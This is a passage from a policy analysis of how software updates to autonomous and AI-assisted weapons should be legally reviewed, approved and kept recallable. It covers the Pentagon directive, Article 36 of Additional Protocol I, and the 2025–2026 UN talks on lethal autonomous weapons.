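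The memorandum is stricter about suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract can forbid a company to do these things, but the company will still be able to do them if it alone holds the signing key, and a contract does not bind adversaries. Meeting the requirement would take something like a second signature, from the government, on every release. The memorandum protects only the United States, not Ukraine or the foreign owners of F-35s.

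CSIS argues that the directive should also cover the software that links sensors, commanders and weapons. It proposes treating that "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The directive currently excludes all unarmed drones and anything that is not a weapon system, so a planning program like QBase could send an armed drone to the wrong coordinates without being subject to the directive.

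*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that changes, the decision to attack may come from command software while the drone only carries it out, and a review of the drone alone would miss how the decision was made.

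Three senior officials cannot approve every change to command software, which includes maps, chat programs and supply records. Requiring their approval only for changes to functions that propose targets or send attack orders would be more practical, though errors can still enter through other software, such as a server that swaps latitude and longitude.

### When does an update make a weapon new?

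Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers usually carry out this review with engineers and doctors. The article does not define "new" or oblige a state to publish its findings.

The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Türkiye is not a party to it either. At the UN talks in September 2026, its delegate said that each state should conduct legal reviews in line with its own obligations, according to an automatic UN transcript.

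Reviewers need a test that separates routine updates from those that require a new legal review. Under the directive, an approved autonomous weapon needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a UN draft on lethal autonomous weapons, would have states review modifications that significantly affect a weapon's anticipated effects or how it finds, selects and engages targets. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, records that the group's chair had changed such wording to "material" because words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is hardly more precise. Three updates to an imaginary attack drone illustrate the difficulty.

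A security patch that fixes a flaw in how the drone checks signatures on orders would not normally need a new legal review, because it doesn't affect how the drone recognises targets. It does need testing, because a mistake could make the drone reject genuine recalls. The patch may also need a new review if it changes something the earlier review relied on. For example, the lawyers may have approved the drone partly because an operator could call it off, and the patch might shorten the time for which a recall is valid.

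The drone's model, which recognised only tanks, has been retrained to recognise military lorries as well. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 vehicles on a road are tanks, and the old model spots 90 per cent of them while mistaking one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. About 1 per cent of its identifications are wrong. Suppose also that 100 of every 1,000 lorries are military, and the new model spots 90 per cent of those but mistakes 5 per cent of the civilian ones for military lorries. It identifies 90 military lorries and 45 civilian ones, so a third of its identifications are wrong. The lawyers' conclusion about tanks therefore does not apply to lorries, and the update needs a full review. Retraining also changes the numbers throughout the model, so the testers should check its performance on tanks again.

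The most serious of the three updates changes the rule on when the drone may attack. A technician changes one setting, with no change to the code, and a drone that had to wait for the operator's approval now attacks unless the operator refuses. This can turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, and the directive then requires senior approval. Lowering the confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 is harder to classify. A commander might call it a decision about how to use the drone, like opening fire at longer range, rather than a change to the weapon. But Article 36 also covers methods of warfare, and a setting that multiplies civilian deaths should be reviewed even if a lawyer classifies it as a tactical choice.

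| Update | Tests under the directive | New senior approval | New legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Yes | No | Only if the earlier review relied on what changed |
| New target class | Yes | Yes, if the drone is autonomous | Yes |
| Attack unless refused | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lower confidence threshold | Yes | Arguable | Yes, unless an earlier review covered the new value |

The size of the software change is therefore a poor guide, since the patch might alter hundreds of lines and the rule change only a single digit.

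### Reviews that take weeks and updates that take days

If a full legal review takes 15 working days and a force releases an update every week, its soldiers will always be flying software at least three weeks old. Russian jamming made Excalibur's guidance obsolete in about six weeks. If it did the same to a version of this software, the review would use up half of that version's useful life. Updates may also become more frequent. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that new Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September.

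Sorting updates by how much review they need saves most of the work. A force with ten types of weapon, each updated weekly, would need 30 reviewers to give every release a full 15-day review. If 80 per cent of releases were patches that needed a one-day check, 15 per cent were retrained models that needed five days, and 5 per cent were rule changes that needed the full 15, the average would fall to 2.3 days and five reviewers could keep up.

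The sorting is the weak point, because a manufacturer in a hurry has an incentive to call an important change a patch. With 520 releases a year, misclassifying one in 100 this way would mean that about five important changes got only a one-day check. Someone outside the company should sort the releases, based on how the drone's behaviour changed in tests as well as the manufacturer's description.

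Reviewers can also approve a range of settings in advance. They might test a confidence threshold between 0.8 and 0.95 over open country, and let commanders choose any value within that range. The directive allows this, since a weapon needs no new senior review while it stays within an earlier approval. The drone should reject any value outside the range. But settings affect one another, so testers need to try the extremes together. Five settings with two extremes each give 32 combinations, and ten give 1,024, so the method works only if the force keeps the number of adjustable settings small.

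The directive lets the deputy secretary of defence waive senior review in an emergency. The waiver does not cover the rules on testing after a software change or the services' general duty to conduct legal reviews.

### The UN draft

Since the 2010s, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its draft of 18 December 2025 is already quite specific about control. States should:

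- ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in good time "and/or" has a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it;
- ensure that the weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that the weapon can carry out autonomously.

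Because the deactivation clause uses "and/or", a weapon with a timer but no receiver would comply with it. The Pentagon plans swarms with "in-field learning", and a swarm that lowered its own confidence threshold in flight would probably breach the clause on mission parameters, unless a person had approved the range beforehand. Türkiye took much the same view in September, declaring that the corresponding paragraph did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human had already authorised.

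The draft has no clause on cybersecurity. It covers bias in training data and operators' tendency to trust machines too much, but not tampering, forged orders, stolen keys or the security of updates. Its clause on reviewing modifications would apply to an update the owner intended, but not to one an intruder planted.

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists four later versions of this text, ending with the final report, so the final wording on these points may differ. The group adopted that report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version leaves out design and development, ethics, and references to predictability, reliability and traceability. Those last three cuts matter for updates because a reviewer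 who cannot trace how a model came to behave as it does can hardly tell what an update has changed.

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also recorded the group's understanding that its description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. This could matter for a drone delivered with an autonomous attack mode switched off. The Pentagon's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the makers intend the drone to function, so the same drone might be semi-autonomous under Pentagon rules but a lethal autonomous weapon under the Geneva group's description.

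### The decision in November

The convention's review conference in Geneva had to decide what to do with the report. Before it met, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the proposal's failure to the convention's consensus rule, which lets any of its 128 parties block a decision.

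Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (Yeni Şafak) reports that the conference chose a milder verb than "negotiate" because some delegations refused to accept that word. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026.

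Human Rights Watch counts 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to five, with nine abstentions. Fakti.bg's *UN begins debate on “killer robots”* lists the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea as the five opponents, and China among those abstaining. Austria argued at a preparatory meeting in September that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

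Opponents think existing law is enough. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the same meeting, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Türkiye did not want the talks to lead to a binding treaty and insisted that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Britain and China both welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept, but neither called for a treaty at that meeting.

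As the opponents note, attacks on civilians are already illegal, whatever the weapon. But existing law has no agreed answer to the questions an update raises, such as when a retrained model needs a new review. Each state answers them privately, and outsiders cannot check the answers.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and restrict the rest. The ICRC (2026) proposes limiting the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as tanks. An autonomous weapon could not attack a civilian lorry carrying ammunition, even though a soldier may lawfully do so. Under this rule the retrained drone could look for army lorries but not for requisitioned ones, which would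 make its high error rate a legal problem from the start. The ICRC called the November decision a missed opportunity.

### Would a duty to keep weapons recallable reduce risk?

A future treaty could turn the draft's deactivation clause into a firm requirement that every autonomous weapon be recallable. If the treaty didn't also require a secure channel, the cheapest way to comply would be an unsigned stop command, like the Polish railways' signal, and the owner would suffer constant false recalls.

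A false recall is bad for the robots' owner, but it usually spares the people near the target, and a treaty on the law of war exists mainly to protect civilians. Even an insecure stop signal may be better for them than none. If a force launches 1,000 drones, the commander later wants to call off ten of the attacks, and recalls work 80 per cent of the time, the signal prevents eight unwanted strikes.

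The benefit can disappear if the channel also carries other orders. If forged redirects sent more than eight of the 1,000 drones to places where each did as much harm as an unwanted strike, the duty would leave people worse off. A weapon that accepted only stop orders would avoid this, provided that stopping did not make it drop a live warhead on whatever was below.

Owners would also bypass a stop function that got in their way, as Strategic Air Command did when it set the codes on its missile locks to zeros. A drone unit that lost half its attacks to false recalls would soon disconnect the receiver. If half the units did so, the number of prevented strikes would fall from eight to four. A security requirement therefore benefits civilians as well as commanders, because crews will leave a stop function on only if they trust it.

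Directive 3000.09 has rules on deactivating weapons and on cybersecurity, but neither set is precise. A treaty could be more exact. The convention's 1996 rules on landmines scattered from aircraft or by artillery require at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allow no more than one in 1,000 to work after 120 days. A rule on recall could similarly set the share of weapons that must obey a genuine stop order within a given time, and require the weapons to reject unsigned, altered and replayed orders.

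Inspectors could test this by watching flights, without seeing any source code. By the rule of thumb for staged rollouts, about 300 successful recalls in a row would show that fewer than one in 100 fails. That many tests would be affordable for a cheap, reusable drone. Inspectors could not tell from the tests whether somebody had stolen a key. A state could also pass with one version of the software and install another the next day, so inspectors would have to return after major updates or be able to check which version the drones were running.
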